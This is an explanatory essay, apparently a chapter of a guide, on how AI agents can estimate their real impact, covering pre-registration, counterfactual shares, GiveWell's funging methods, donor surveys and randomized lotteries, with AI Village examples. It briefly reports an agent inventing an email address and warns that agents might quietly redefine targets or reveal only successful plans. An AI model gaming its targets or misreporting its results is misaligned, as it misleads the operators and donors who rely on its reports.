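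1. Model: does the AI system perform as intended?
2. Product: does it engage and keep users?
3. User: does it change what users think, feel, know and do, in ways that serve the goal?
4. Impact: do people with access to it end up better off?

Each level depends on the one before it, since people tend to abandon a tool that gives bad answers, and an abandoned tool can't improve their lives. Opus 4.1's screener more or less passed the first level and failed at the second. That finding is more useful than "no impact" because the next agent can see from it what to work on. Ohlenburg and Gandhi make the same point about FarmerChat, an AI adviser for farmers. They write that if its randomized trials find no effect, the team should ask at which level the theory of change broke down.

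The framework is for products with users, so an agent that raises money or lobbies a council has to adapt the middle levels. It also shouldn't assume that the levels must be evaluated in numbered order. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* reports that organizations often learn about user behavior while the underlying model is still changing. They mostly want to know enough, early enough, to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause.

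### The plan the agents lacked

A plan for the same two weeks could have fitted on a page:

| Item | Entry for October 20, 2025 |
|---|---|
| People | Adults in one county who qualify for SNAP and don't receive it |
| Primary outcome | Number who start receiving SNAP by January 31, 2026, beyond the number expected without the screener |
| Early indicator | Number who finish the form by October 31 after a local organization sends it to them |
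| Harm indicator | Number wrongly turned away, among 50 users whose answers a benefits adviser rechecks |
| Stop if | No organization has agreed to send the link by October 27, or the adviser finds three or more people wrongly turned away |
| Who measures | The Village's organizers, from the local organization's records |

Even a plan this short needs the words "beyond the number expected". A federal shutdown disrupted SNAP payments across the United States in November 2025, so a simple count of new recipients could have made a good screener look useless.

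The agent chooses one primary outcome before acting because, with many measures, it will usually find one that rose. If a project has no effect and the agent checks ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The agent can still record the other nine measures, but it can't make one of them the primary outcome after seeing the results.

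The harm indicator is there because a count of successful claims would miss anyone the screener hurt, such as the ten people in the first section's invented example who gave up on their benefits.

Agents can drop a failing approach. When Reddit blocked the launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro invoked the "Sunk Cost Trap" and told the others to switch to email. But it dropped only the channel and kept the screener, which had no more users than before. Under the stopping rule in the table, the agents would have ended the screener on October 27 and had several days left for something else.

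Agents can also spend too long planning. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* reports that when the organizers earlier asked the agents to design a benchmark and test themselves on it, the agents wrote and edited documents for about two weeks, until a human told them to start doing things. Claude Opus 4 then began producing working prototypes in about 25 minutes each. An operator would be wise to limit planning to an hour.

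### Outcomes slower than the run

An agent whose run ends on October 31 can't observe who is receiving SNAP in January. The simplest remedy is for someone else to check later. The operator puts the date in a calendar, sets aside money for the check and keeps the contact details, because the agent may be working on another goal or may no longer exist. Until then, the accurate result to report is "not yet known".

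An early indicator can guide decisions in the meantime, but only as far as there is evidence that it leads to the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that irregular heartbeats precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular heartbeats they had suppressed. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

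A third approach is to choose a project whose slow causal links other people have already tested. For example, researchers have run many randomized trials of giving cash to poor households, so an agent that raises money for a well-run cash program doesn't have to wait years to learn whether cash helps. It still has to find out whether the donations would have happened without it, which is hard, but it can start studying that within two weeks. For short runs this is probably the best of the three approaches, although it rules out new ideas.

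### Keeping the plan out of the agent's reach

Pre-registration means publicly recording the plan, including its primary outcome, before the results exist. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed over those years, including the standard of ordinary care.

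An agent has an additional reason to register its plan before acting. As it rewrites its own notes, it could unintentionally change a target from "100 people finish the form" to "100 people reached". For most projects, it is enough to send the plan to the operator, who keeps a dated copy in a folder the agent can read but not change.

Sometimes the plan has to stay secret for a while, for instance because recipients would behave differently if they knew about it. The agent can then publish a hash of the plan on the first day and the plan itself at the end. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same string, changing a comma gives a different one, and in practice nobody can find a second text that matches. Anyone can therefore recalculate the hash to check that the plan is the original. If the plan is short enough to guess,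 the agent should add random characters to it before calculating the hash.

Anthropic uses this method for software flaws that its Claude models find, since publishing the details too early would help attackers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the company never removes a hash from its public ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. Agents should follow the same rule, because otherwise an agent could register ten plans and reveal only the one that worked. They should also have someone else date their plans, because the ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated the hash.

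Plans also have to change as new information comes in during a project. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* describes evaluation as a rapid cycle of deployment and improvement. An agent can work this way and still have a fixed target if it records a new date and a reason for each revision, keeps the old version on file, and judges results by the version that was in force before they arrived.

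### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Registering an outcome in advance might have prevented a dispute over the same ledger. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers do. For this work to reduce break-ins, a suspected flaw must be confirmed, reported to the software's maintainers and patched, and users must then install the patch.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Garrity compared the 217 with all 37,966 findings. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he added that findings had grown by 11,813 since September and fixes by only 15.

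On the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026), the number of patched flaws is 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains the difference. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied, and only 217 of those carry the status "fixed" in the ledger. The choice of denominator matters even more:

| Flaws fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
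| 217 marked as fixed | 37,966 findings, mostly unreviewed | 0.6% |
| 217 marked as fixed | 5,083 fixed or reported, by Garrity's count | 4.3% |
| 629 patched | 5,087 reported, by Anthropic's count | 12.4% |

The lowest figure is an unfair measure of repairs because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, but even the highest figure is only one in eight.

Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment by publication, but its dashboard describes confirmed flaws as only one proxy for impact, and patches as a more reliable but delayed one. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from Anthropic, gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had not passed, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many are overloaded. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partner companies fix in their own products. Mozilla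 alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

The 90-day argument still had some force in November, because more than half of the ledger's entries had appeared after September 8. It does not explain why so few of the older entries changed status, although unmarked fixes might. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing, for each month's reports, the share patched after 90 days and after 180 days.

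The project also needs a harm indicator, because each false report takes up a maintainer's time. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its tone, but Anthropic's own numbers also include far more flaws found than fixed.

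### Overhead ratios

Many donors used to judge a charity by its overhead ratio, the share of its spending that goes to administration and fundraising. The ratio is easy to calculate from public accounts but doesn't measure results. By this measure, a charity that spends 95% of its budget on a useless course ranks above one that spends 70% on a good course and the rest on competent managers and a trial. In 2013 the heads of GuideStar, Charity Navigator and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, three American organizations that inform donors about charities, published an open letter against this "overhead myth". They accepted that an extreme ratio can help expose fraud or bad management.

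An operator could easily repeat the mistake by tracking the share of an agent's time spent on "real work" such as outreach. That measure would count checking answers, asking organizations what they need and following up in January as waste. Overhead can be wasteful, as it was on the last day of the poverty goal, but an operator can find out by asking which link in the chain the work was meant to strengthen.

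### The case for hits-based giving

A more serious objection to the whole procedure is that agents who must name a measurable outcome and a date may favor projects that are easy to measure, such as handing out mosquito nets, over projects that could matter more, such as changing a law. Aid agencies face a similar problem. Wickstead and Ritchie (2026), in *Bracing for Impact*, would like to compare donors by the impact of their aid, but no measure works across sectors, so they are developing a way to compare how well donors design their projects instead.

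Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the best-known case for the other side in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". He argued that a funder can accept that most of its grants will fail if a few succeed enormously, as venture capitalists do with start-ups. One of the essay's examples is Katharine McCormick, whose money paid for much of the early research on the contraceptive pill. A grant with a 5% chance of producing $100 million in benefits is worth $5 million on average, more than a grant certain to produce $2 million.

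But the 5% is someone's estimate, and it is hard to check. Even if it is right, a funder who makes 20 such grants has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing every one fail, so a long run of failures doesn't show whether the funder was bold or deluded. The famous successes don't help much either, because people rarely write about equally bold grants that failed.

These replies count against vague long shots more than against long shots in general. Ambitious Impact's guide includes a proposal for a charity that would lobby governments to limit salt in food, and cites an estimate that such campaigns succeed about 15% of the time. A plan can include that figure and list the meetings or draft laws to expect after a year if the campaign is on course. An agent should do the same before acting, because otherwise it could later excuse a project that never had a chance by saying it was always a long shot.

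Operators may eventually be able to check such odds better than foundations can, because they can run the same kind of project many times. If 200 independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, about ten should succeed, and 200 failures would show that the estimate was wrong. But attempts by copies of one model are not independent, because the copies tend to have the same blind spots, so 200 failures might all have the same cause.

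## Estimating what would have happened anyway

The screener's plan counted new SNAP recipients "beyond the number expected without the screener", and somebody has to supply that number. A trial would give the best answer, but trials take time and most small projects will never have one. Before a trial, or without one, an agent can make a desk estimate from what it can learn by reading and asking:

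impact ≈ observed result × counterfactual share − displacement.

The counterfactual share is the fraction of the result that would not have happened without the agent. Displacement is the money or effort that others withdrew because of what the agent did. Charities and their evaluators developed these corrections for human projects, but no published test appears to measure how well agents apply them to their own work.

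Suppose an agent raises $10,000 for a food bank in September. Regular supporters give $3,000 of it, which they would have given anyway when the food bank's own letter arrived. Another $2,000 comes from people who would have given it in December. The other $5,000 would never have reached the food bank without the agent, so the counterfactual share is 50%. But some of the donors then give $1,000 less to a homeless shelter, and the county cuts the food bank's grant by $500 because its balance looks healthy. The agent's estimated impact is 10,000 × 0.50 − 1,500 = $3,500.

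The $3,000 is a case of replacement, in which the agent does what someone else would have done. Probably Good (2023), a careers advice organization, gives the example of a doctor who may save many lives directly but has a smaller counterfactual impact because other doctors would have treated some of the same patients. Replacement may be even more common among AI agents, since anyone can start another copy of the same model. If an agent fixes a bug in popular software, another agent might have fixed it a few hours later.

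The $2,000 is a case of acceleration. The food bank gets the money three months early, which is worth about $25 at 5% annual interest, or much more if the food bank would otherwise have closed in October. When a result keeps producing benefits, the agent can estimate its impact by multiplying the benefit per month by the number of months gained. If a screener adds 40 claimants every three months and the county would have launched an equally good one a year later, the agent's impact is 160 claimants, even if people use its screener for ten years.

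Displacement is harder to notice because the shelter's loss and the county's cut would appear in other people's accounts, not in the agent's records. The agent also has to avoid subtracting the same dollars twice. If it calculated the share by asking donors whether they would have given the money to any charity, it has already subtracted the shelter's $1,000.

The share is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. If it could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the estimate for the food bank runs from $1,500 to $5,500, and the agent should report that range. The agent should also include the share it expects in the plan it registers before the campaign starts.

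### Counting other funders' money

GiveWell calls displacement "funging", from "fungibility", and uses "leverage" for a charity's influence on how others spend their money. Over the years it has counted other funders' money in three ways, and in a 2018 post it used an invented example to compare them. A charity buys $5,000 worth of magic pills. The purchase is certain to make the government spend another $5,000 distributing them, which saves 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

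| Method | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs equally (2011) | $5,000 + $5,000 = $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Discount the government's costs by half (2014–2016) | $5,000 + $2,500 = $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved (since late 2017) | $5,000 | 1,000 − 250 = 750 | $6.67 |

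The discount in the middle row is a half because the government's alternative is half as effective as the pills. The pills save one life per $10 that the two parties spend, while the alternative saves one per $20.

GiveWell considers the last method the closest to the charity's true counterfactual impact. If the charity buys the pills, 1,000 people live, compared with 250 if it keeps its $5,000, so its money saves 750 lives. The middle method is meant to make the same correction, but it subtracts the government's lost opportunity from the cost, even though the loss was in lives.

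The three methods agree only if the government's alternative is as effective as the pills. It would then save 500 lives, and each method would give $10 per life. Counting everyone's costs equally therefore amounts to assuming that the other funder would have spent its money just as well. If the alternative were worthless, the first method would still give $10, but the other two would give $5. If the alternative would have saved 1,000 lives, the charity would have achieved nothing by diverting the government's money, but the first method would still give $10. An agent that lobbies a city council to fund its project should therefore find out what the council would cut.

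The change made a large difference to GiveWell's estimates for some charities. Its estimate for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats intestinal parasites, was twice as favorable as it would have been with all costs counted equally. Governments and drug companies covered about 60% of the costs of the charity's programs, and GiveWell expected that they would otherwise have used most of those resources less valuably. The estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, was 0.8 times as favorable, because other funders would have paid for some of its distributions.

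The pill example makes leverage look better than it usually is, because it assumes the charity caused the government's spending. Suppose a donor offers to match every dollar an agent raises. The agent could report twice what it raised, but if the donor had already decided to give the full amount, the match added nothing, and the donor used the offer to get the agent to raise more. GiveWell (2011) warned that the higher your claimed leverage, the more likely someone else is leveraging you. It guessed that your true impact is higher when the other funder adds well under a dollar for each of yours, because that funder is then more likely to be responding to you.

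### The chance that someone else would pay

Nobody knows for certain what another funder would have done, so GiveWell now works with probabilities. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) describes this approach for a program that gives children preventive malaria medicine. Its researchers estimated a 20% chance that one of the two largest global malaria funders would step in if GiveWell didn't fund the program in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. If one of them would have stepped in, GiveWell's grant frees that funder's money for other work, which GiveWell estimates is about 14% as valuable per dollar as the malaria program.

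If p is the chance that the other funder would have paid and v is the relative value of its freed money, the fraction of the program's value that GiveWell can claim is

(1 − p) + p × v.

This is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.14, or about 83%, for Sokoto and 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14, or about 44%, for Togo. A grant in Sokoto therefore keeps nearly twice as much of its value, before accounting for any other differences between the two places. GiveWell's full estimates were about 30 times the value of giving people cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, so displacement explains a good part of the gap.

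A reader asked in the comments whether GiveWell had chosen these percentages arbitrarily. A staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses" and that GiveWell publishes a range around them. The staff member added that GiveWell has to choose a number because it has to decide on the grants.

An agent can improve its guess by checking what happened to those it didn't help. GiveWell has looked at mosquito net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but did not fund, and found that other funders picked up some of them. Agents could do the same with little effort. Suppose an agent offers to build websites for charities, has time for 20 of the 40 that ask, and checks on the other 20 three months later. If six of them now have a website, roughly 30% of the charities it helped would have had one by then anyway, and the launch dates show how much time the agent's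 help saves. The agent should choose which 20 to help at random if it can. If it turned down the charities that seemed most able to manage alone, it would overestimate how many of the others would have managed without it.

GiveWell has done little of this. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) reports on problems that GiveWell's staff found when they deliberately looked for flaws in their own research. They had planned to look back at programs they had nearly funded, to see whether anyone else paid and how long it took. Most of that work had not begun by the end of 2025, partly because cuts to American aid had disrupted everyone's plans, although GiveWell had commissioned a $197,000 outside review. A staff researcher quoted in GiveWell (2025) described a substantial risk of both missing urgent gaps and filling gaps that another funder would have filled.

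GiveWell's response to the cuts suggests another way for an agent to limit displacement. GiveWell made some "recoverable" grants, under which the charity returns any unused money if American funding resumes before the campaign starts, so it did not have to predict correctly whether that would happen. An agent can similarly offer to start work for a charity on Friday unless a volunteer has taken the job by then.

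### Nets from other sources

A funder can be right that nobody else would have paid for a program and still overestimate its effect, because some of the people it reached would have been fine without it. GiveWell had assumed that only about 5% of people would get a mosquito net outside a mass campaign. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), that figure matched the randomized trials GiveWell relied on, which were about 30 years old. Since those trials, clinics had begun handing out nets at vaccinations and prenatal visits.

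After consulting surveys and experts, GiveWell raised its estimates of the share of children under five who would use a net even without a campaign. The new estimates ranged from 23% in Nigeria to 29% in Zambia. Assuming every child sleeps under a campaign net, this revision lowers the share who gain protection from 95% to about 72%, a drop of roughly a quarter. Using its models, GiveWell estimated that the campaigns were 20% to 25% less cost-effective than it had thought. It didn't change any grant decisions, because the nets still looked good enough to fund.

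The trials' comparison groups accurately showed what happened without a campaign in the 1990s, but conditions had since changed. An agent that takes a counterfactual from an old study should check whether the same help has become easier to find. For anything involving software, it very probably has. Checking can also raise an estimate of impact. GiveWell had assumed that vaccination rates in northern Nigeria would climb quickly without a program that pays parents to vaccinate their children. Newer surveys suggested a slower rise, which made the program look 8% to 20% more cost-effective.

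Both corrections can apply to the same grant. If there is a 60% chance that nobody else would have paid for a campaign, and 72% of the children would have had no net without it, the counterfactual share is 0.60 × 0.72, or about 43%.

### Giving What We Can's pledges

Organizations that raise money for other charities have to estimate what their donors would have done without them. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities for life. Its *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, estimates that the average new pledger will donate about $100,000 over a lifetime, and credits the organization with about $15,000 of that. It also estimates that Giving What We Can produced $16 million in value for effective charities in 2025 at a cost of $2.3 million, a "giving multiplier" of 7.

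The $15,000 reflects several adjustments, so it doesn't mean that only 15% of pledgers' donations are counterfactual. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) lists the adjustments made in the previous evaluation, which arrived at the same two figures. Giving What We Can subtracts the donations that would have happened without it. It also discounts future donations because they may be worth less than present ones, counts only money that goes to charities it considers highly effective, and uses surveys to allow for gifts that donors never recorded.

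The counterfactual share itself is probably well above 15%. *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (Whitfield, 2025) collects the shares from four recent estimates for organizations of this kind. The best guesses range from 26% to 50%, and the figures meant to satisfy a skeptic range from 17% to 20%. With a share of 30%, the other adjustments would have to halve the total to bring 100,000 down to 15,000 (100,000 × 0.50 × 0.30).

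These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the 2023–2024 evaluation, Whitfield's best guess was a multiplier of 6. Using the skeptical value for every input at once lowered the multiplier to 0.9 and the value of a pledge to $6,000. Whitfield treats those two figures as a lower bound, because they would be right only if Giving What We Can were wrong about every input in the same direction.

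The multiplier had been 30 in the evaluation before that. Much of the fall was real, because annual costs had risen about two and a half times while new pledges had slowed. But the estimated value of each pledge also fell by about 35%, which Whitfield attributes mainly to new data and methods, not to worse pledges. An agent that changes its method between two campaigns should recalculate the old result with the new method before comparing the two results.

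The evaluation also found that only about 30% of pledgers were still recording donations five years after they signed. Some of the others may have been giving without reporting it, but surveys found no clear sign that most of them were. An agent that collects pledges should therefore count them as outputs, and wait until donations are made before counting an outcome.

Giving What We Can also cautions that its multiplier is an average of past work, which may differ from the return on the next dollar. GiveWell (2021) illustrates the difference with a charity that first spends $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and then $2 million in places with less malaria, at $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life saved. Similarly, if an agent emails its best prospects first, the average result of its first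 50 emails will overestimate the average for the next 50.

### Asking people what they would have done

Most estimates of a counterfactual share for donations come from short surveys of donors, and the results depend heavily on the survey. In August 2026, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, announced a review that used data from 22 effective-giving groups in more than ten countries to recalculate each group's estimate on a common basis. Among groups with roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the apparent difference came from method rather than from the donors. If that proportion holds for two groups that report shares of 60% and 35%, then 15 of the 25 points between them come from method. Two agents that wrote their own questionnaires therefore can't tell from the results which is the better fundraiser.

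A common method would make the answers comparable, but they would still be wrong if people don't know their own counterfactual. There is some evidence that they can know it. Mueller and Gaus (2018), in *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions*, ran 40 small randomized trials of a seven-minute German video about organ donation, with 20 people in each. Half of each group watched the video, rated their knowledge of the subject or their attitudes to it, and then estimated what their ratings would have been without it. The other half gave ratings without watching. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, were as follows:

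| Measure | Viewers | Viewers' guess without the video | Non-viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 5.00 | 3.96 | 3.74 |
| Attitudes | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.40 |

The viewers' guesses were almost exactly right for attitudes, but for knowledge they implied an effect of 1.04 points when the true difference was about 1.26. Mueller and Gaus concluded that the method was accurate under all the conditions they tried. But the viewers rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test. The same researchers had also found in an earlier experiment that self-estimates were less accurate for behavior than for attitudes, and they suggested this was because behavior has too many causes for people to weigh.

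In *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, Lam and Valencia (2019) asked 81 graduate students, who had been in their programs for about two and a half years on average, to rate their research skills. A random half also rated the skills they had when they started, and the others rated the skills they would have had if they had never enrolled. The two sets of answers were nearly identical. When people are asked how they would be without an intervention, they seem to recall how they were before it. The two are the same for a seven-minute video, which may be why Mueller and Gaus's viewers did so well, but over two years people learn and change whether or not they enroll.

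A much larger study of a longer program found the same problem. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned more than 20,000 applicants to an American job-training program or to a control group. About 18 months later, interviewers asked participants whether the program had helped them get a job or do better at work. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006) compared their answers with the effects the experiment implied and found little relationship. The answers were related to how much a person's earnings had changed since before the program and to the type of training the person had received. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to estimate the effect on each participant, partly from groups of similar people. Participants may also have been thinking of benefits other than pay. Still, the result agrees with McCord's finding that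 men misjudged what their counselors had done for them.

Donors are better able than trainees to estimate what they would have done otherwise. They made one decision, usually recently, and many of them know what else they would have done with the money. The agent should still ask them for facts as well as a guess, as it should with the screener's users. For example, it can ask whether the donor had given to this charity before, whether they had already planned to give this year, and whether they will now give less to anyone else.

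Whitfield's toolkit recommends neutral wording, several versions of the survey with differently framed questions, and putting the most important question first. It also recommends weighting each answer by the size of the gift. Suppose nine people give $20 each and would not have given otherwise, while a tenth gives $820 and would have given it anyway. The organization caused 90% of the gifts, but only $180 of the $1,000, or 18%, is new money. Some organizations do find that their largest donors are less likely than others to say that the organization caused their gifts.

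Missing replies can bias a donor survey just as they bias an agent's inbox, so Whitfield suggests following up with a sample of the people who did not answer. If 30 of 100 donors who gave equal amounts reply and report a share of 60%, while a follow-up with some of the other 70 finds 20%, the combined estimate is 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 20%, or 32%. An organization without a survey can start from the shares that similar organizations have found.

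### The AI Village fundraisers

That last method is the only one available for the AI Village's fundraisers, which have no published donor survey. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the 2025 agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,984. Of this, $1,481 went to Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public and sent out a press release. According to AI Village, the donations came mainly from people watching the agents.

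The 2026 agents raised $510 in a similar number of hours and made several websites, a quiz and a promotional video. But fewer people were watching, partly because humans could no longer join the chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

We can't rank the models by these totals, because a total depends on audience size as well as on how persuasive the agents are. The 2026 total was about 26% of the 2025 total. If the audience had shrunk by 80%, the newer agents would have raised nearly 30% more per viewer than the older ones, but if it had shrunk by half, they would have raised about half as much per viewer. The 2025 total also combines the results of different sets of models, because the organizers replaced three of the four original agents along the way. Those models also had help from humans in the chat.

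The newer agents did choose their audience, and they deserve blame for aiming most of their promotion at other AIs, which seldom have money to give. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, and there is no sign that its comments brought in donations.

The agents' effect on donations depends on what the donors would have done if nobody had asked them. Some may have been regular givers who simply used the agents' page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had posted about the fundraiser on a forum for effective altruists, who try to give where their money does the most good, and many of them already support charities like these. Rethink Priorities' review challenges the common assumption that such donors would have given anyway, so it would be a mistake to count none of their donations as new. Other donors may have been viewers who gave on impulse because they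 enjoyed the show, in which case almost all of their money was new.

The table applies a range of shares to both totals. The first three are the most skeptical figure and the lowest and highest best guesses from Whitfield's toolkit. The 80% is an assumption for the case in which most donors gave on impulse.

| Counterfactual share | 2025 ($1,984 raised) | 2026 ($510 raised) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | $337 | $87 |
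| 26% | $516 | $133 |
| 50% | $992 | $255 |
| 80% | $1,587 | $408 |

These figures include no further deduction for displacement. The toolkit's shares are meant to exclude money that would have gone to effective charities anyway, and the 80% case assumes that donors did not cut their other gifts. On these assumptions, the agents caused between about $340 and $1,600 in donations in 2025 and between $90 and $410 in 2026, before running costs. The ranges overlap slightly, so the totals alone can't rule out that the 2026 agents caused more new donations than the 2025 agents. That could be true if nearly all of the 2026 donors gave on impulse and nearly all of the 2025 donors would have given anyway, but this is unlikely.

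The money may also have done its good somewhere other than where the donors sent it. GiveWell gives the example of a $50 gift to Helen Keller International, one of its top charities. If GiveWell was already going to fill that charity's funding gap before moving to the next program on its list, in this case mosquito nets, the gift frees $50 of GiveWell's own money for nets. The $50 isn't wasted, but the donor has in effect paid for nets.

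The agents could have narrowed the ranges considerably by asking on the donation page, "If you had not seen this fundraiser, what would you have done with this money?" Donors might have said they would have given it to the same charity now (replacement), to the same charity later (acceleration), to another charity (displacement), or not at all (new money). The agents would have had to ask at the time of the gift, because they had no reliable way to reach donors later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote an email to thank the donors but made up the address to send it to.

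## Randomising the agent's own actions

An agent that helps hundreds of people can estimate its impact by comparing them with similar people it has not yet helped. This is better evidence than a donor's guess about what they would have done without a fundraiser. If the agent decides by lottery whom to help first, the comparison becomes a randomized trial.

Other ways of choosing weaken the comparison. If an agent answers requests in the order they arrive, the people at the front of the queue are probably the most organized, and many of them would have managed alone. If it picks the neediest first, it helps the people who were least likely to manage alone. A random draw doesn't depend on anything about the people, including facts the agent can't know.

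The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright set out the arithmetic. In simplified form, Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, write the result of a trial as a sum:

difference between the group averages = average effect + chance imbalance.

The imbalance is the gap that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had received help, perhaps because one group happened to contain more people with a caseworker. Over many draws it averages to zero, so the difference between the groups equals the effect of the help on average. This works even if nobody understands why people finish or abandon their forms. In a single draw the imbalance is almost never exactly zero, but it tends to be smaller in larger groups, and statisticians can calculate how large it is likely to be.

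Trials of social programs are often expensive because researchers have to find participants, deliver the help and track everyone down months later. An agent may already have a list of people who asked for help and a log of what it did for each. The main extra work is measuring outcomes for the people it did not help, who barely appear in its logs.

But an agent may have no good reason to make anyone wait. A charity with three caseworkers has to make some people wait, while software can often serve everybody at once. Delaying people only to learn something burdens them. A lottery is easiest to justify when something else already limits the pace, such as a budget or a person who has to approve each message. Otherwise, the agent can randomise between two kinds of help. This shows which one is better, but not what either achieves compared with no help.

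### A lottery for 400 applicants

Suppose 400 people ask an agent for help with a benefits application, and it can serve only 200 of them this month. The procedure has four steps:

1. List everyone who is eligible, and close the list. Anyone facing an emergency, such as an eviction, gets help immediately and stays out of the draw.
2. Draw 200 names with a random number generator, once, and store the result where the agent can't change it. The agent should not pick the names itself, because language models asked for a random choice tend to favor some options over others.
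3. Measure the same outcome for all 400 people on the same date, before the second group gets its turn. Here the outcome is whether the person has completed an application.
4. Compare everyone assigned to go first with everyone assigned to wait, whatever they did afterward.

At the end of the month, 92 of the 200 people served (46%) have completed an application, compared with 76 of the 200 on the waiting list (38%), who had no help from the agent. The best estimate is therefore that the agent caused 92 − 76 = 16 completions, even though it could truthfully report 92.

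How far could chance have moved that figure? The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error in the difference, is

√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −1.6 to 17.6 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 trials out of 100. For the 200 people served, the range runs from about 3 completions lost to 35 gained. Because this range includes both losses and gains, the agent should not claim to know whether its help works. It should report 16 extra completions along with the range.

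People are often tempted to break the fourth step by comparing only those who replied with the whole waiting list. Suppose that 50 of the 200 people offered help never reply to the agent, and only 5 of them complete an application. Of the 150 who do reply, 87 complete one, or 58%. Comparing that 58% with the waiting list's 38% gives an effect of 20 points, but the waiting list also contains people who would never have replied, whom the agent can't identify. If the offer made no difference to the 50 who ignored it, all 16 extra completions came from the other 150, and the offer raised their completion rate by 10.7 points.

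The gap can be large, as it was in a trial of an AI stethoscope. Doctors used the device less and less as the trial went on. When the researchers took account of which patients it had examined, they found more than twice as many cases of heart failure in the group with the device. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, accepts that this may be a real benefit but points out that the evidence is no longer really randomised. It depends on how well the researchers matched the patients, as in a non-randomised study.

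### How many people a trial needs

A rule of thumb gives the number of people to put in each group:

people per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. With that many people, a trial has about an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes zero, if the true difference is d. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power.

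| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 46% against 38% completing an application | about 610 |
| 42% against 38% completing an application | 2,400 |
| 3% against 2% replying to an email | 3,900 |
| 2.5% against 2% replying to an email | about 14,100 |

Halving the difference the agent wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. The lottery above, with 200 people in each group, had only about a 37% chance of detecting a true effect of 8 points. If the agent receives 400 requests every month, it can hold three monthly lotteries and combine the results, which gives it 600 people per group and close to the power it needs.

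An agent can easily send 7,800 emails for an experiment, but they take up the recipients' time, as the kindness week showed. Learning that one subject line gets one more reply per hundred is seldom worth bothering thousands of strangers.

Small trials can also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 200 people per group, the interval excludes zero only if the estimate is about 9.6 points or more. If the true effect is 4 points, every positive result that passes this test overstates it by a factor of at least 2.4. An agent that runs many small trials and remembers the successes will collect exaggerated results, so it should discount a surprisingly good one.

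### The Penda Health trial

Rare outcomes require even larger trials. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, rather than a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. It is one of the few AI services that researchers have tested for its effect on patient outcomes, although it is not an autonomous agent, because the officer makes every decision.

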